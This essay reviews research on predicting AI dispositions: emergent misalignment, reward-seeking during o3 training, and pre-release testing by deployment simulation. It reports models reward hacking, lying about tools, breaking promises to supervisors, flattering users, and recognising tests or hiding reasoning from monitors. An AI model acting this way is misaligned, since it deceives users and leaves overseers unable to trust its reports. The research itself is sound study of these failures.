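Someone who reads a dataset for side effects makes a judgement about one case. A theory of where dispositions come from should also tell people what to expect from kinds of training that nobody has tried. For the main theories, the record so far is:

| Claim | Stated | Result known | Outcome | What a rival account would have expected |
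|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text about misaligned AI makes a model less aligned | March 2025 | Early 2026 | Mostly right before post-training, mixed after it | Post-training erases whatever the text taught |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code brings out a malicious character | February 2026 | February 2025 | Fits, but the result came first | Unsafe code and little else |
| This doesn't happen if the user asks for insecure code | February 2026 | 2025 | Fits, but the result came first | The same code has the same effect |
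| Archaic bird names bring out a nineteenth-century character | February 2026 | 2025 | Fits, but the result came first | Archaic bird names and little else |
| Permission to cheat in training limits other misbehaviour | February 2026 | 2025 | Partly fits, but the result came first | Permission makes no difference |
| Teaching an assistant to feign ignorance makes it more willing to lie | February 2026 | No result yet | Open | Lies only on similar questions |
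| Harm after narrow fine-tuning is greatest on prompts similar to the training data | August 2026 | August 2026 | Supported in the paper that made the claim | An evil character does harm on any subject |
| Reinforcement learning can make a model pursue whatever its grader rewards | 2023 or earlier, as a possibility | July 2026 | Increased during one training run | The model defers more to every authority |

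### Text about misaligned AI

On 2 March 2025, Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He argued that a model that learns to predict blog posts about powerful AI having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He specified a cause and the direction of its effect, but not the size. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the idea "pretty hypothetical".

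In the comments on Turner's post, a reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents about AI. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that the more interesting test would be to mix such documents into the pretraining data and see whether the effect stayed strong.

The AI Futures Project expected its own writing about misalignment to have little effect on models. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argued that anything its members write is "a drop in the ocean", because models already learn from thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people.

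In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the pretraining test by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI, about 9% of the text, filtered out. The last two each learned from ordinary text plus about 7 million synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

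The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles. None covered the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

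| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results support Turner's claim, since it chose the misaligned action less often in both sets of scenarios. The results from the model with extra documents about misaligned AI are weaker evidence. Its rate rose by only six points on the matching scenarios, from 45% to 51%, and not at all on the others. Because the researchers presented the two actions in both orders, a model that ignored their content would score about 50%. The rise therefore took the model from slightly better than random to about random, which does not show that it had adopted bad goals.

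Adding documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect. The same idea implies that good examples would help, but not that they would have so much more effect than bad ones. The fall to 9% may instead have happened because the model had read thousands of documents giving the aligned answer to each scenario. The fall to 6% on scenarios without matching documents makes this less likely, although both sets of scenarios draw on writing about AI safety and deal with similar dilemmas.

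The AI Futures Project's point still holds, because we can infer little about the effect of one document from the effect of 7 million. The group also proposed removing misalignment scenarios from training data if the concern proved important, and the filtered model's results suggest that this would help.

### How much survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI did so 9% of the time. The gap was 25 percentage points, compared with 36 before post-training, so post-training did not override what the models had learned earlier in this experiment.

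Contrary to what Turner's hypothesis implies, the model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. When they added the same kind of documents only towards the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training. Whether such documents make a finished assistant more or less misaligned therefore seems to depend on when they are added, a factor absent from the 2025 claim.

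Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI training, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than a commercial developer's. It included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the power-seeking and deception in the scenarios.

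Training on documents about aligned AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. This counts slightly against the character account. If the documents give well-behaved characters more weight at the start, those characters should also have more weight after the same harmful fine-tuning. Perhaps the fine-tuning provides so much evidence for a bad character that the starting weights hardly matter.

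Even so, Turner's hypothesis is the strongest candidate in the table for a prediction made in advance. He published it before the experiment, which other people ran, citing his post as an influence. He correctly predicted the direction of the effect for models without post-training. However, his hypothesis was about misalignment in general, and the researchers tested it on models they had built for the purpose.

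### Emergent misalignment came before the theory

According to the character account, a model learns to play the kind of character who would have given the answers it was trained on. Marks and colleagues published their version on 23 February 2026, a year after emergent misalignment was first reported. They wrote that their theory "predicts" emergent misalignment, meaning that the result follows from it.

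Marks and colleagues don't claim to have originated the idea that language models play characters, and they cite versions from 2022 onwards. Under the rule of use-novelty, the older idea could still get credit for emergent misalignment, because nobody had used that result to construct it. But the idea had been around for about three years when Evans surveyed other researchers, and they still found the result highly surprising. Either few of them believed the idea, or it did not clearly imply the result.

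There is good reason to think the theory did not predict how models trained on insecure code would behave. Marks and colleagues associate insecure code with malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters, but a careless programmer would produce the same code. A forecaster who had thought mainly of the careless programmer would have expected more bugs and wrong answers, and no praise for Hitler. It is easy to give the careless programmer little weight once the outcome is known.

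A control experiment provides better evidence. Researchers kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. A model fine-tuned on this data did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code is not enough to cause the change, and the user's request matters too. The character account explains this easily, because giving insecure code to a teacher who wants it is helpful. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising the child for real bullying teaches bullying.

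Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training tied the habit to the request, so that the habit appears only when the model gets a similar request. Bhalla and colleagues used the same method with this aim. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the model on harmful questions worded like the training prompts. If the model has learned to play a helpful teacher, it should behave well on those questions too.

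### Permission to cheat

The same method works to some extent on reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating, such as getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which training models to cheat made them misbehave on unrelated prompts. Telling the models in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the unrelated misbehaviour.

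The experiment with requested insecure code came first, so anyone who accepted the character account's explanation of it could have predicted this result. Marks and colleagues don't cite such a prediction, and their post came later. The prediction would also have had to allow for partial success, since Højmark and colleagues note that inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the benefit of permission to incentives. If a developer says that cheating is fine, the reward and the stated instructions no longer conflict, so the model has less reason to learn to follow the reward against the developer's wishes. On the character account, permission works because cheating is no longer evidence of a dishonest character. Both explanations fit what happened. They might predict different results if the developer gave permission but made clear that it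 disapproved. The instructions and the reward would still conflict to some extent, but a character who cheats with permission wouldn't be breaking any rule.

### Bird names, the Terminator and Hitler

In 2025 researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. Asked about other topics, the model sometimes answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for example saying that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who uses such names is probably from that period, so the model also behaves in other ways like a person from that period.

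This result also came before their post, but the character account gives a forecaster far fewer characters to choose from here than it does with insecure code. Most people asked who would write these bird names would think of someone from an earlier century, so a forecaster could plausibly have predicted the outcome from the data.

A model could produce this result without adopting a character, though. Archaic bird names mostly occur in old books, alongside other facts and opinions of the time. A model that had learned to produce the kind of text these names appear in would also give the old number of states. The experiment counts against the view that fine-tuning teaches only the narrow task, but not against the view that it teaches the model to produce a type of text.

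The researchers also trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator, the opposite of its behaviour in training. Someone who knew the films and thought in terms of characters might have predicted this, but someone who assumed that fine-tuning only spreads the trained behaviour to similar prompts would not have.

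In an interview introduced by Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans describes a similar case. A model was trained on Hitler's innocuous preferences, such as his favourite soup and favourite composer, and began to identify as Hitler. A safety audit would have passed the data because no single preference is harmful, but a reader who recognised the biography would have known which character to expect.

In all three cases the researchers chose material that points to one period or person. The data behind a commercial assistant rarely describes anyone so clearly, so most quirks are harder to foresee than these outcomes were. It would also help to know how many combinations the researchers tried, because if most attempts to evoke a character this way fail, a forecaster who relied on the character account would often be wrong.

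### What the character account predicted in February 2026

Marks and colleagues also used their theory to predict the effects of training that developers might do in future. Their most definite prediction concerns assistants that have to keep their system prompt secret. A developer could train the assistant to say that it doesn't know what the prompt is, or to say that it can't share it. Both answers protect the secret, but the first is untrue, and they predict that training on it will produce a character more willing to lie.

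This would be a fair test, because the two versions could use the same questions and nearly the same wording. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each version, then check how honest both copies are about unrelated matters, such as whether they had finished a task. If the character account is right, the copy that feigned ignorance should be less honest in general. If fine-tuning effects depend instead on similarity to the training data, that copy should lie mainly about its own instructions. The post describes no such experiment.

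Other consequences are harder to test. Marks and colleagues warn that training an assistant to deny having emotions could backfire, because the model might infer that its character is hiding something. They also suggest that a character which believes people have mistreated it could come to resent them and sabotage its developer. Both claims are about what might happen, with no rate or timeframe given. Tice and colleagues had already found support for a third claim, that good role models in the training text lead to better assistants, in a study the post cites.

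Marks and colleagues themselves report a test that one strict version of the theory failed. This version holds that a model still only predicts text after post-training, and that the assistant is one of the characters in that text. The model therefore should not favour the assistant's wishes when it continues somebody else's words. The researchers wrote a user's message that asked for the answer to an easy probability problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the outcome and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it tended to pick the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

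Marks and colleagues accept that this counts against the strict version, but show that several looser versions can explain it, such as one in which the assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. They similarly suggest that bizarre mistakes, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's denial of correct sums, happen when the model tries to play a coherent character and fails. But the idea of a helpful, knowledgeable character gives no reason to expect Haiku's error. Murray and colleagues attribute it to accidental patterns in the post-training data, where a forecaster could at least look for signs of it.

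Forecasts about one model's characters may not carry over to another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied how answers change when a prompt asks the model to play a character, such as a cautious or an adventurous person. Training altered these effects unevenly, and in some models a fitted pattern predicted answers to new questions. But when the researchers transferred the pattern from one model to another, it did worse in 40 of 42 cases than multiplying every effect by the same number. They studied characters set by prompts, which may behave differently from those that result from training.

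### Similarity without a character

In August 2026 Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that similarity is enough to explain emergent misalignment and no evil character is needed. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training data:

distance = 1 − cos(activations on the test prompt, average activations on the training prompts)

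The cosine distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They gave each fine-tuned model 822 real user prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored how evil the answers were. Answers tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

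The distances existed before the harmful training, so they are suitable for forecasting. But Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best correlation in each model, which a forecaster could not have identified in advance. They show that many other layers give a similar pattern, so this is probably a minor problem. They also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation. Averaging removes a lot of random variation, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate.

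Another limitation is that the distance only ranks prompts by how strongly the training will affect them. A forecaster has to know already that the effect will be harmful answers. Nobody could have derived the praise for Hitler from the insecure code and this formula alone.

In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended. A model has more opportunity to do harm when asked for advice than when asked to translate a sentence, whatever it has learned. Li and colleagues found no such link for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

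To compare their view with the character account, they looked at models that play an evil character without any fine-tuning. They told some to be evil in the system prompt and showed others eight examples of evil answers. If emergent misalignment is a switch to a generally evil character, all these models should do harm on the same sorts of prompts. The correlations between distance from the insecure code and evil answers were:

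| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Three of the models behaved quite differently after fine-tuning than when told to be evil. OLMo, however, showed the same decline with distance in both cases, even though it had not trained on the insecure code when it was told to be evil. For OLMo, the decline may depend more on which prompts invite harmful answers than on their similarity to the training data.

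The results are evidence against a wholesale switch to one evil character, but Marks and colleagues had already said that their theory does not require one. In their account, post-training leaves a range of characters, and the conversation helps determine which one appears. A model could play a malicious character when a prompt resembles the harmful training data and a decent one otherwise. This makes the theory consistent with the results but harder to distinguish from Li's.

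### Two experiments on which the accounts differ

Li and colleagues also changed the format of training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice. Across the models and datasets, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. The similarity account gives reason to expect this, since everyday questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. The character account gives less reason to expect it, because someone who writes dangerous medical advice into a program seems no better than someone who says it aloud.

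The result for requested insecure code points toward the character account instead. The misalignment disappeared when the user asked for insecure code, even though the code stayed the same and the prompts were still about programming, so their distance from everyday questions presumably changed little. On the character account, the request matters because it changes what the answers imply about the writer's intentions.

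| Change to the training data | Character account | Similarity account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bad advice, written as code | Little change | Much less harm on everyday questions | About half as much |
| Same insecure code, but the user asks for it | Harm disappears | Little change | Harm disappeared |

Each account fits the result of one experiment but needs an extra assumption to fit the other. Supporters of the character account can say that the model has learned separate characters for coding and conversation, while supporters of the similarity account can say that a request for insecure code changes how the model represents the prompt. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody would have needed them if the results had been different. Researchers could check the second assumption by measuring the distance for the requested version. They could also combine the two changes in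 one experiment, with four versions of the same data, and write down beforehand which change should matter more under each account.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Vetter and colleagues steered misaligned models back to nearly their original behaviour by adjusting a single feature, which suggests that something like a character controls a wide range of answers. But Li and colleagues found that directions for misalignment do not always carry over between datasets. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had brought out the same evil character, removing either direction should have helped.

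Li and colleagues also found a result that neither account explains. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, but the evil scores for different versions of the same question had ranges of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A stray word would be unlikely to make a malicious person kind. Distance to the training data didn't predict these changes either, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. Li and colleagues got better predictions, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75, by fitting a new direction to the fine-tuned models' scores. This method requires training the model first, so it can't forecast the effects of training.

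### Reward-seeking in a training run for o3

In a more general version of the reward account, a model trained to score well may learn to pursue the score itself. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model pursuing the score behaves the same as one trying to do what the developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

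Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of it on made-up articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure of reward-seeking is:

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate of the style when the grader rewards the opposite

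A model that ignores the grader and follows the leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

The gaps between other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation) stayed comparatively flat. This makes it more likely that reinforcement learning specifically increased attention to the grader. If the model had become more responsive to any authority, or better at absorbing made-up documents, those gaps should have grown as well.

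In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Copy of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. So learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, but learning that it rewards honesty made the model keep most of its promises. The comparison covers only two points in one training run, but with about 300 answers per condition, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

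It is less clear whether anyone forecast the increase. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier writing on models that pursue reward, including work by Carlsmith from 2023, so the possibility was familiar, but describing a possible failure is much easier than predicting that it will grow during a particular run. OpenAI had also reported elaborate reasoning about oversight by the end of capabilities-focused training. If the researchers had seen these signs before they designed the measurement, they had good reason to expect what they found, and that reason came at least partly from observation.

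The character account gives little guidance here. Marks and colleagues thought that much larger amounts of post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character. But their impression was that their theory had not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A strong grader gap could come from such a goal or from a character who cares a lot about grades.

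The study did lead to a forecast. In a summary published on 21 July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) expect reward-seeking to grow, because every leading developer is doing more reinforcement learning and models increasingly understand their own situation. The forecast gives a direction but no size or deadline. OpenAI could test it by calculating the same gap for later models at the same stage of training, but outsiders could do so only if OpenAI gave them those intermediate copies.

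### Forecasts that name a quirk

None of these claims is about a specific quirk of an assistant that people use. Turner wrote about misalignment in general, and the February 2026 predictions concern broad traits such as dishonesty. The forecast about reward-seeking comes closest because it applies to future commercial models. But Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking before safety training, which might hide or reduce it in the released product.

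The theories could support more specific forecasts if the forecaster knew how the model was trained. Before OpenAI first used the Nerdy reward, an employee who believed the reward account could have predicted that whimsical language would spread to users who had not chosen the Nerdy personality. They would have had no basis in the account for predicting goblins in particular. Someone may have made a forecast of this kind in an internal document or an obscure forum post. But unless it had a date and named a behaviour, nobody could tell it apart from the many general warnings that training has unexpected effects.

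## Can testing a finished model reveal its quirks before release?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

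OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's testers sensed a problem before it launched the GPT-4o update. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users who got the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of the experts who spend time talking to each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

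The trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so if a model learned to flatter users during training, the flattery would also improve its trial results. OpenAI's early explanation was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

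OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. These tests would miss quirks other than sycophancy, as would screening training data for sycophancy.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a method that depends less on guessing which prompts will cause trouble. Deployment Simulation works as follows:

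1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade each reply for a list of known faults, and search the replies for faults that aren't on the list.
4. Use the share of replies with a given fault as the forecast of its rate after release.

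After release, staff run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast. Most safety tests can't forecast these rates because their prompts are deliberately difficult, so a model that fails 10% of them may fail only one in 10,000 ordinary requests.

Suppose the grader finds a fault in 10 of 100,000 simulated replies. Then:

estimated rate = 10 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01%

standard error ≈ √10 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.003%

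The 95% range for the true rate is about 5 to 18 per 100,000. Even if the simulation is perfect and the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the estimate will be off by a factor of 1.5 or more about one time in five, by chance. Sampling four times as many replies would halve the relative error. If the grader finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000.

Rates this low matter because so many people use the product. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them got one reply a week, a fault in 10 of every 100,000 replies would occur 50,000 times a week.

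### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or praise for extremism, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background.

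The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release. They report that nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore late but still blind to the outcome. These are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

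| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast was very accurate. The rate of lying about tools, which includes inventing their results, more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The fourth is less reassuring, because the simulation did not predict any of the 2.5-fold rise in emotional reliance, one of the listed faults closest to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

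The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of those cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

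The simulation got all four GPT-5.4 cases right, but those are only four of the 13 cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so they showed no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the challenging prompts were right in 7 out of 10 cases, compared with 54% overall, and the simulation was right in 9 out of 10.

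Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a median error of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for simply assuming that the model would repeat GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults, but the results did not support the registered hypothesis that it would do better overall.

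The simulation did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption of no change for 8 of 11 faults. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least that factor in these cases. Nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. But developers most need to know about large changes, and last year's rates cannot predict them.

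The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. They concluded that with a perfectly realistic simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that most of the problem came from software that generated replies differently from the system serving users, and say they have since fixed it. Testing that explanation will require forecasts for another release.

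### The same test with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies for 19 faults, and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT.

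In 95% of cases, the prediction was within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this means a factor of about 11:

10^1.04 ≈ 11

If the rate estimated from public data is 10 per 100,000, the real rate is probably between 1 and 110 per 100,000. That range is too wide to decide whether a particular fault is tolerable. But the real rates of different faults vary by factors of up to 10,000, so the method can still separate common faults from rare ones.

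It also detected a habit specific to GPT-5.1, which engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use. Those old conversations could not have contained examples of the trick for the model to copy, so the habit must have come from the model itself. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often they showed each fault, the rankings from public and private data had an average correlation of 0.57.

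Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the rest. Few people asked chatbots to carry out long tasks in 2023, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two messages from the user. Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the grader made the predictions only slightly worse on average, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

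### Searching for faults nobody has listed

The simulated replies can also reveal new faults. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking before the release. Calculator hacking was the only new form of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. However, they already knew what there was to find when they ran the search, and the behavior was fairly common, so the result gives little idea of how many subtler faults the search would miss.

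Researchers predicted that no new misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A search of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. The conclusion assumes that the search would detect any fault that appears at least ten times, which nobody has tested. It also covers only misalignment. A search for misalignment would not be expected to report GPT-5.4's goblin metaphors, which finally prompted OpenAI to look for their cause.

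Researchers can also generate prompts instead of waiting for users to write them. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) at the research group Transluce published more than 175,000 transcripts of odd or harmful replies from six openly available models. They used two kinds of search. One uses access to the model's internals to repeatedly modify a prompt, bringing the model closer to a chosen behaviour. The other writes and tests prompts in bulk. A judge model then answers a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each reply shows the behaviour.

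The team grouped the results into over 1,300 patterns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about a lifeboat dilemma. Inkling, another of the six models, suggested an intimate encounter when asked about cleaning grout. Someone writing tests in advance probably wouldn't have thought to check for either response.

Even so, these searches are only partly open-ended, because the judge needs a definition of what to look for. Automated searches also exploit gaps in such definitions. An early version of the self-harm judge counted putting ice on the skin as dangerous advice. People had to review the transcripts over several rounds, while a language model rewrote the questions until the judge's verdicts matched the reviewers'.

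Anthropic has published a similar search, which looks for categories of ordinary requests that lead a model to violate a written description of its character. Across seven models, it found replies to innocent questions that included sexist course names and enthusiastic recommendations of contraband. Because the search looks only for violations of the description, it would miss a habit that violates none of the stated principles.

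A catalogue like WeirdChat does not show how often users will see a behaviour. Some of its patterns appear in 1% of replies to the relevant prompts and others in nearly all of them, but the rate in use also depends on how often people send such prompts. If one message in a million resembles the prompt and the model misbehaves half the time, the fault will appear once in two million messages. OpenAI puts the lower limit of its simulations at about one in 200,000, so they would probably miss this fault. A developer could use a prompt search to find a rare fault, then use real conversations to estimate how often users send similar prompts.

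### Rare faults and new uses

Larger simulations help with rare faults only up to a point. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate, but they have not yet done so.

More old conversations won't help if people start using a model in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff saw failures that none of the existing pre-release tests had caught, and the company paused access while it built new tests. Conversations about short tasks contain few situations like these. The standard simulation also generates just one reply per conversation, so it can't show a habit that builds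 up over many turns, as Claude's bliss does. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but those experiments looked at the average accuracy of their estimates.

The graders' list of 20 faults includes reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, but not ordinary flattery. If OpenAI had simulated the April 2025 update and used this list, the graders might have caught the most harmful replies and passed the rest.

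### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even a well-designed test gives the wrong rate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from real use or from a test:

| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
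| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 apparently relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations contain few of these clues because real people wrote the requests.

The advantage is harder to keep when the model uses tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, from the coding work of OpenAI's staff. At first, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses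 and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Better models may still notice signs of a simulation that GPT-5.4 could not. OpenAI has since acknowledged that inconsistent tool responses can expose a simulation, and that a scenario which convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The UK AI Security Institute found that models couldn't reliably tell replayed tasks from the originals, but could still somewhat recognise scenarios generated to test safety. OpenAI saw models reason more about oversight during reinforcement learning. This reasoning also appeared in games and tests of ability, so more training of this kind could make the problem worse.

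Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one study, OpenAI found that models which often reason about grading respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though they didn't accurately predict how often models would respect warnings.

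GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how these difficulties can combine. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, so some of the drop may come from faults that were harder to see. In separate tests by Apollo Research, Astra rarely misbehaved, but Transformer quotes Apollo as saying that this is not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

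### A forecast that needs no theory

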